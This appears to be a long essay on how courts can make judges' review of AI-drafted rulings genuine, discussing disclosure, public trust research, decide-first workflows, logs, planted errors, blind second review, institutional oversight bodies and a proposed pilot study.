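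Disciplinary bodies can ask the questions that appeal courts avoid. Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham, said judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers because conduct rules require them to be competent and diligent (ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*). But the R Street Institute, an American think tank, finds that judges face few formal consequences for AI errors, while lawyers face fines and public embarrassment.

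A disciplinary body would also have trouble proving its case. Grassley asked both judges how people had reviewed their rulings, a question much like those American courts have refused to let losing parties ask since the *Morgan* cases. Both judges replied that the normal review had not happened. Their answers were easy to believe because they were embarrassing. If Wingate had written that he had read the order closely and missed the errors, Grassley would have had little to check that against, since neither judge described any record of the prompts, the drafts or the time spent on them. Testimony from the intern or clerk might have helped, but there is no such witness when a judge works alone with a chatbot.

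### Whether courts should tell the parties

A court could make the parties' task easier by telling them when it has used AI. American courts have mostly left this to judges. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described interim guidance under which federal judges and staff should verify all AI output and "consider whether" to disclose its use, and to whom. Bloomberg Government reported that the office declined to share the guidance itself. California's rule is similarly lenient, and in Los Angeles the duty to disclose ends once a judge edits the draft.

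The case for disclosure is that people can't question a use of AI they don't know about. Estefanía argued that because the Esquel judge had not recorded his use of AI, neither the parties nor her court could trace his reasoning. She thought judges must state in their rulings what help they asked AI for.

In August 2026, a South African judge disclosed in the judgment in *Absa Bank v Masina* that ChatGPT had been used to check the evidence. Masina had fallen behind on payments for a Mercedes and claimed that the bank had failed to credit some of the payments he had made. The judge asked ChatGPT to compare his payments with the bank's ledger and wrote, "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate" (Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*). The bank won. Masina now knows which part of the ruling came from software and can check it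 line by line against his own records. But he learned this only from the judgment, so he could not challenge the figures before the judge relied on them.

Chubut's high court made the most principled argument against disclosure. It held that making a judge account for the materials behind a decision would threaten judicial independence. Judges consult books, colleagues and precedents without listing them. Another argument is that the losing party is entitled to reasons it can test, and if those reasons are sound, it loses nothing by not knowing how the judge arrived at them. A duty to disclose could also invite appeals about the software when nobody can find a mistake in the ruling.

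The R Street Institute argues that lawyers must file accurate documents whatever tools they use, so knowing that AI helped does not change their duty. The same is true of a judge's duty to the parties. But a court checks what lawyers file, and the other side has a strong reason to challenge it, whereas a judge's ruling takes effect as soon as the judge issues it. The people checking a ruling start later and know less about how it was written.

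Disclosure is also hard to put into practice. Neals thought it important to distinguish drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools, many of which now include AI that users can't avoid. If courts had to disclose both, nearly every ruling would carry the same notice, and litigants would learn to ignore it. A judge also can't disclose AI use that staff hide, as Neals's intern did.

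Disclosing the use of AI may also lead litigants to trust a sound ruling less. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, regardless of whether it was true or who had written it.

The secrecy argument works well against questions about what a judge was thinking, but less well against questions about which passages a program wrote, because a judge can answer those without revealing any private deliberation. A general statement that the court "may use AI" gives the parties almost nothing to check, unlike a notice that names a specific task, as the one in *Absa* did.

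Even the better kind of notice does not prove that the judge reviewed the draft. The judge in *Absa* reported checking the figures and probably did, but a judge who had barely looked at them could have written the same sentence. A judge could also sincerely believe that a faulty check had worked. Mawson describes another South African judge who, as an experiment, asked ChatGPT about a doubtful citation in a lawyer's application. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the case existed and was relevant. Current models make this mistake less often, but a judge who relied on one to check a draft could honestly tell the parties that the draft had been checked, even if the model had missed errors.

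### Public trust and minimal review

If neither the parties nor an appeal court can observe the review, a court might point to public confidence instead. People tend to regard machines' decisions as less fair than those of human judges. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether human review changes this. In two experiments with 7,651 participants in total, they described sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say.

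Participants rated the algorithm acting alone as less fair than the human, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar summary from NJB, reports that the researchers also varied how thoroughly the judge reviewed the case, and that even a brief review closed the gap.

Human review removed the whole gap among White participants and among conservatives, but only part of it among Black liberals. According to the seminar summary, the gap was already smaller among Black participants before any review. People who expect less fairness from human judges may see less fairness lost when a machine replaces the judge, and may be less reassured when a judge reviews the machine's output, though other explanations could fit equally well.

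The participants were judging short descriptions and had not just lost a case themselves, but the findings agree with a good deal of other research. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of that research, reports that adding a human makes people more comfortable with AI even when the human changes nothing. People assume that they could persuade a human to reconsider, ask for an explanation, or hold someone responsible if things go wrong. A judge who has only glanced at the draft gives them much less of this than they expect.

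The participants had some reason to react as they did, because a judge with the final say can still respond to an objection, which an automatic decision may not allow. Courts also need people to accept their rulings, so perceived fairness has some value of its own.

But public trust is nearly useless as evidence of what judges do. It could show whether judges read their drafts only if people trusted courts less when judges read less. Chen and colleagues found that a brief review restored trust, as a thorough one did, even though participants knew how the judge had reached the decision. The public in Los Angeles or Riverside has no such description, so its trust can hardly be a better guide.

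The experiments also weaken the argument that courts should keep quiet about AI to avoid losing trust. Most participants who knew that a judge had consulted an algorithm thought the procedure was as fair as purely human judging. A court that disclosed its use of AI and mentioned the judge's review might lose very little trust. The AI-label experiments suggest that disclosure does reduce trust, but they measured whether people believed a piece of text, not whether they thought a procedure was fair.

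Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. This can happen without anyone intending it. A court could introduce review in good faith and find that the public was satisfied. If it then let its judges spend less time reading each draft as the caseload grew, its surveys would give it no reason to stop.

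## Ways to make review real, and what they cost

Courts can change how judges work so that careless review is harder to do or easier to detect. Most of these changes use up some of the time the software saves. The invented court that issues 1,000 orders gives a rough idea of how much. Its judges took 60 minutes to write an order by hand, and careful reviewers took 30 minutes to check an AI draft, which saved 500 hours. Suppose also that the 60 minutes consisted of 25 for reading the filings, 25 for writing and 10 for checking.

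### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Judges who reach a decision before seeing the AI's draft have something to compare it with, which is meant to help them catch errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 150 people in Spain, who were not judges.

Each participant read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants also saw a rating of the defendant's probable guilt, supposedly from an AI system. The rating was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the rating.

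In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong rating were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But once the first group saw the rating too, its accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for the other group at the same step, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Few people accepted the wrong rating. Of the 74 who had decided first, ten ended up agreeing with it, 32 gave the right answer, and the other 32 chose "medium" probability, a compromise between the evidence and the machine's rating. A judge can compromise like this on damages but has to find a claim either on time or late, so it is hard to know how a judge with the same doubts would rule on a motion.

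A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Participants were more accurate before they saw a wrong rating. Afterwards, only 31.3% of those who had decided first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. A fluent draft might be harder to resist than these ratings, which came without reasons.

So deciding first may not be enough if judges can then quietly change their minds. A court could ask the judge to record a result and a main reason before opening the draft, and to explain any later change by citing something in the file. Nobody seems to have tested this. Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that the AI give a second opinion on the human's decision and that a third person examine any disagreement.

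*AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), by a Louisiana judge, sets out the most detailed workflow for judges who want to decide a case before AI drafts the ruling. It bans AI from the first of ten phases, in which the judge's chambers read the briefs and the record, identify the errors alleged on appeal, and work out a direction. AI may then write a neutral memo without conclusions. Staff test its grasp of the case by asking for the best argument on each side, and keep a list of its errors. AI drafts a ruling only after the judge has chosen the result and supplied the reasons, and a person then checks every factual statement against the record.

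Schlegel's guide is one judge's advice and gives no figures for errors or time. He recommends starting with short matters because he thought in September 2025 that many tools were unreliable on long records. He also tells chambers to compare AI-assisted rulings with traditional ones every month, so a court that followed his advice would at least produce some evidence.

Deciding first has its own weakness. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, quote the study of Shenzhen judges who decide first and then have a model write the reasons. The study's researchers warned that judges can easily overlook errors that agree with their decision, because the model always supports it. Deciding first therefore protects the ruling from the software's mistakes about the result, but not from the judge's own. Schlegel's request for the best counterargument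 should help if the judge is still willing to change the decision.

A court could also build the order of work into its software. Schlegel's *The Order of Work* proposes a system in which the AI tools stay locked until a law clerk or other staff member certifies that they have considered the filings and completed an initial analysis. The drafting tools unlock later, after the judge has also reviewed the record and set a direction. The lock would work even if people forgot the rule, but Judge Clark, who signs drafts unread, would presumably let his clerk click the button and go on signing them. That would be easier for him than inventing a result and a reason for a case he hadn't read.

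In the invented court, a judge who decides first spends 25 minutes reading and ten checking the draft. This saves the court 417 hours per 1,000 orders, compared with 500 when judges start from the draft and review it carefully, and 833 when they start from it and hurry. Deciding first therefore reduces the time saved by about a sixth in a careful court and by half in a hurried one.

### Links to the exact passage

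Links from each statement to its source also help judges catch errors, and they are the only safeguard here that clearly saves time. The software records where it found each fact and opens the file at that passage when the judge clicks the link. The Stanford tool that made students faster and more accurate worked this way.

If a judge needs a minute to check a factual statement without a link and 15 seconds with one, links cut the time to check a draft with 40 such statements from 40 minutes to 10. Schlegel would have the court's software insert links in the parties' briefs as soon as the briefs arrive, so that judges could check those more easily too.

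Links don't help a judge notice a fact that the draft leaves out, such as the injured tenant's date of birth. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman favour keeping the whole document on screen with the important parts highlighted, and also describe showing several AI answers side by side. If one summary mentioned the tenant's age and two did not, the difference would give the judge a reason to check the document.

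The software could also list every document in the file that the draft never cites. The tenant's hospital record would be on that list, and a careful judge might wonder why the draft didn't cite a medical document in an injury case. Reading the list would take a few minutes for a small file, but for a large one the list might be so long that nobody would read it.

### Logs of time, edits and rejections

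Logs can help hold judges accountable for the decisions they sign. The software can record when a judge opened the draft and the file, which passages the judge changed, and whether the result changed. If someone later asks whether the judge reviewed the ruling, the log provides some evidence besides the judge's word. Utah's electronic warrant system shows that such records can reveal a great deal, although its judges and the researchers still disagree about what the recorded times mean.

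Rates of agreement between officials and software are easy to misread. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk. Police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The officers may have deferred to the software, or they might have reached the same answers without it.

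A log becomes much more useful if the judge records an answer before seeing the AI's, which the EDPS suggests as a way to detect automation bias. Suppose a judge and the software initially disagree in 100 cases, and the judge switches to the software's answer in 60 of them. If independent reviewers think 45 of the switches were improvements and 15 were mistakes, the court has an estimate of how often switching helped and how often it hurt, which it couldn't get from a count of edits.

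Logging takes almost none of the judge's time. Even at 30 seconds each, recording first answers for 1,000 orders would take about eight hours. The greater risk is that a court sets targets based on what the log records. A judge who must make edits can replace "however" with "but", and one who must spend 20 minutes on each draft can leave it open while doing something else. A quota for rejections would be worse, because judges would have to reject good drafts to meet it.

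Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, shows how targets can weaken review. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but according to the EDPS, management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

### Planted errors

A court can measure how many errors its judges catch by planting some in the AI output. Airports already test security screeners this way, with software called Threat Image Projection. It inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted the threat. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends it to keep people alert when real threats are rare.

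A court would take a closed case with a known answer, change the names, and prepare a draft order with one serious mistake. It would mix this draft in with the judge's other work and prevent it from taking effect, so no real litigant would depend on the result. After the judge had signed or rejected the draft, the software would reveal the error.

If a court planted only invented citations, its judges would score too well, because citations are easy to look up. Omitted facts and misapplied rules would make a harder and more useful test. The court should also plant the errors itself instead of leaving this to the supplier, because a supplier that knew which drafts were tests could make the errors unusually easy to catch. Uber did something similar, as Ho and Martin recall, when it identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, full of cars that never arrived.

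Planting 20 errors per 1,000 orders would take ten hours of judges' time, at 30 minutes each. If staff needed an hour to prepare each one, the total would be 30 hours, or 6% of the 500 hours saved. Planted errors might also keep judges more vigilant by making wrong drafts less rare. In the version of the court with very good software, where only 20 real drafts in 1,000 were wrong, judges would see a wrong draft about once in 25 instead of once in 50. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training relied on it less blindly afterwards, but nobody has tried planted errors on judges.

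Planted errors are better for measuring a court than for ranking its judges, because twenty errors are too few to grade one judge. If she caught 16 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If ten judges caught 160 out of 200, the range for the group would narrow to roughly 74% to 86%.

### Blind second review

Planted errors show whether judges catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. To find other kinds of mistakes, a court can have a second person decide a random sample of real cases. That person gets the file but sees neither the AI draft nor the first judge's ruling. If their results differ, a third judge looks at the case. The EDPS describes this as a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle" and notes that it stops the first judgment from influencing the second.

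The comparison is useful only if the second reviewer is good enough. Schlegel argues in *Beyond Human in the Loop* that reviewers' quality and experience matter, so courts can't assume any human will do. But experienced judges also disagree with one another, as the 61 federal judges did over the car accident. So before blaming disagreements on the software, the court would need to know how often two judges disagree about rulings written without AI.

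Reviewing 5% of the 1,000 orders, at 35 minutes each, would take about 29 hours, again 6% of the savings. A sample that small often misses rare errors. If 20 of the 1,000 orders are wrong, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none will be among the 50 sampled. A court could sample more heavily where errors are most likely to go unnoticed, such as cases in which the defendant never responds.

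Reviewing a sample of rulings directly helps only the people whose cases the court selects, and it may help them too late if the ruling has already taken effect. The court can prevent this by holding the selected rulings for a few days until the second reviewer has finished. Other litigants benefit only if the court uses what it finds to change the software or the way its judges work.

### Judicial independence and who holds the data

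Judges have good reasons to fear these records. A presiding judge could use them to punish a colleague whose rulings are unpopular. A losing party could demand the log and argue that 11 minutes was too short. That would reopen questions about a judge's deliberations that American courts have refused to allow since the *Morgan* cases. In California, an election opponent could advertise that a judge had missed a third of the planted errors. Judges might respond by working to improve their numbers or by avoiding the software.

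The case for keeping some records is that judicial independence protects a judge's decisions from pressure, and testing whether the judge noticed a mistake planted in a closed case puts no pressure on any decision. This doesn't mean everyone should see the results, and much depends on who holds them.

The supplier is probably the worst choice. Ho and Martin point out that an AI company with a case before a judge could adapt its legal strategy to that judge's prompts. The court's administrators are more trustworthy, but they may also control the judge's workload and want the project to succeed. Government ministries are also a problem. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, prefers state-built systems to private ones but warns that the executive usually controls their funding. It also says courts must never require judges to use AI or adopt its proposals.

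Ho and Martin propose a secure testing environment that the judiciary runs itself. The judiciary would control the interface, the logins and the evaluation records, while the models stayed on their makers' servers under a central contract. Stanford University runs a similar system for nearly 40,000 people. It employs one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. NCSC's *AI sandbox* already lets court staff try a tool based on ChatGPT while their data stays in a cloud that the center controls. These systems are for experiments and don't archive live rulings, but they show that suppliers don't have to hold the data.

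A reasonable arrangement would give each judge their own results in private and publish only figures for the whole court. An outside research body would keep the individual records, under rules that barred their use in discipline, promotion or appeals. With a group as small as the six judges in the Los Angeles pilot, even an average might reveal something about each judge, so a small court would have to pool its results with others.

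This protects judges but puts litigants at some disadvantage. The tenant could learn that the court's judges catch 80% of planted errors, but not whether the judge in the tenant's own case read the file.

### Oversight by institutions

All of these safeguards rely on one judge to review each draft. Banks has doubts about that role because of judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases. She proposes involving judges in a different way, which she argues would meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act and protect judicial values more reliably.

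*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a related paper from Tilburg University, argues that responsibility should not rest only with judges, who may lack full control over the systems they use. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review. Such a body could decide which tasks the software may do, test it on closed cases, choose how drafts appear on the judge's screen, and check samples of rulings once the software is in use.

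This approach has a separate body test the software for many of the errors that matter, instead of relying on individual judges to catch them. Testing is much better than individual review at finding a mistake that the same software makes in 100 courtrooms. Each judge might see one case in which a draft ignored the rule that pauses a deadline for children, and dismiss it as unimportant. A body that tested the software on 50 such cases would see the pattern. It would use little of the judges' time, and many courts could share the cost of its staff.

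The main objection is that a body that checks the system as a whole does not answer for any one litigant's case. If the software is right 98% of the time, a tenant's case may still be among the 2% it gets wrong. That tenant needs someone who can explain the decision and change it, not an annual report on accuracy. The judge may also blame the body that approved the software, while that body blames the judge who signed the order.

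A court could reduce that danger by dividing responsibility clearly. The judge would answer for the ruling, and the body would answer for the choice of software, its known error rate and the conditions in which judges reviewed its drafts. The tenant would still need an ordinary appeal.

The oversight body for courts would also need real power, including at least the power to suspend a tool. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS that group could not change how the algorithm was applied. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS also describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to build distrust into oversight, partly by giving overseers fixed terms and publishing tests of how well human review works. Fixed terms would make it harder for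 overseers to grow too close to a supplier.

### Giving AI whole tasks

Another proposal is to keep the work of judges and AI separate. The court would divide judging into tasks and give AI only those that are well defined and need no judicial skill, such as transcribing hearings, removing names from published judgments or checking page limits. The court would test the software on each task as though nobody will check the result. Judges would find the facts, apply the law and write the reasons without AI.

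Limiting the software to routine work would make true the premise that the time saved comes from such work. It would also make responsibility clearer, since no ruling would mix a model's reasoning with a judge's. The R Street Institute reports that Judges Goddard and Rodriguez already keep AI away from decisions that need more discretion, such as bail or custody. But both also use it to work with case records, so they don't follow the strict version of this limit.

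The line between routine tasks and judicial work is hard to draw. A chronology seems routine, but the software can leave out the date that decides the case. Even a transcript can change the result if it turns "I did not see him" into "I did see him", although people who were in the room can correct that error. A court that took the division seriously would have to leave summaries, chronologies and rankings to the judge unless the software had passed a very demanding test for omissions.

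The strict version also gives up most of the savings. If AI took over only five minutes of clerical work per order, the invented court would save 83 hours instead of 500. That would do little for McCormack's single mother, who is still waiting for a ruling. A ban on drafting also may not stop people from drafting with AI, as Judge Neals discovered when his intern used ChatGPT.

A more awkward objection is that assigning tasks by ability might give AI some that supporters of this proposal want to keep for judges, such as the legal question that GPT-5 answered better than federal judges in the car accident experiment. Supporters can reasonably reply that the parties are entitled to a human decision even if it is less accurate, but they would then no longer be relying on the claim that judges make fewer mistakes.

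### A pilot that tests oversight as well as speed

None of these arguments can establish how well judges review AI drafts, but a court could run a pilot and find out within about 18 months. The pilot would begin with motions already decided in another county, so that nobody's case was at risk and the judges would not remember the results. Three experienced judges from elsewhere would first read each file and try to agree on the right answer. If they could not, the court would use that motion to measure how long reviewing the AI draft took, but not how accurate the review was.

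Some files would contain a trap, an easily missed fact or rule that changes the result, and the AI draft would omit it. The pilot would exclude invented citations, since software can find those. Forty judges, chosen at random instead of from volunteers, would each work in all three ways that involve a judge, in random order.

| Arm | What happens | Motions per judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The judge reads the file and writes the order | 12, including 4 traps |
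| Draft first | The judge starts from the AI draft and can open the file | 40, including 4 traps |
| Decide first | The judge reads the file, records a result and reason, then opens the draft | 40, including 4 traps |
| Software alone | The court scores the original drafts, with no planted errors or review | None |

Each arm with a judge would produce 160 attempts to catch a trap. That should be enough to distinguish judges who catch 60% of errors from judges who catch 80%, even though one judge's answers tend to resemble each other. The six judges in Los Angeles would produce only 24 attempts. Four groups of ten judges would each get a different set of 92 motions, so the results would not depend on a handful of cases.

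The court would measure the share of traps that judges caught, the share of correct drafts they made wrong, and the minutes they spent reading, checking and rewriting. In the decide-first arm, it would also count the judges who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the draft. The unaided arm would show how many traps judges miss anyway, so the difference between that arm and the draft-first arm would measure over-reliance. The court could also survey the judges, mainly to see whether their opinions matched their results.

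The court could use these figures to calculate whether review would correct more errors than it added if there were no traps and the software made errors at its ordinary rate.

Given the times assumed for the invented court, each judge would spend about 55 hours on this, or roughly an hour a week for a year. Including the time of the three judges who set the answers, the total would be about 2,700 hours. A court that saved half an hour per order would make up that time after about 5,300 orders.

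Judges who know they are in an experiment will probably read more carefully than usual. The court would therefore follow the experiment with six months of live motions, using whichever AI arm had produced fewer wrong orders. It would tell the parties, log the judges' first and final answers, and send 5% of rulings, or 20% of those where one side had not responded, for blind second review before release. A research body outside the court would hold the individual records.

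Before testing starts, the court should publish which results would lead it to expand the tool, change it or stop using it. A sensible minimum for expansion is that judges using the tool issue no more wrong orders than judges without it, and still save time after correcting its drafts. If the software did just as well alone, the court might still expand its use. But it would have to justify doing so by the software's accuracy and repeat the tests after every update, because it could no longer cite the judges' review as the safeguard.
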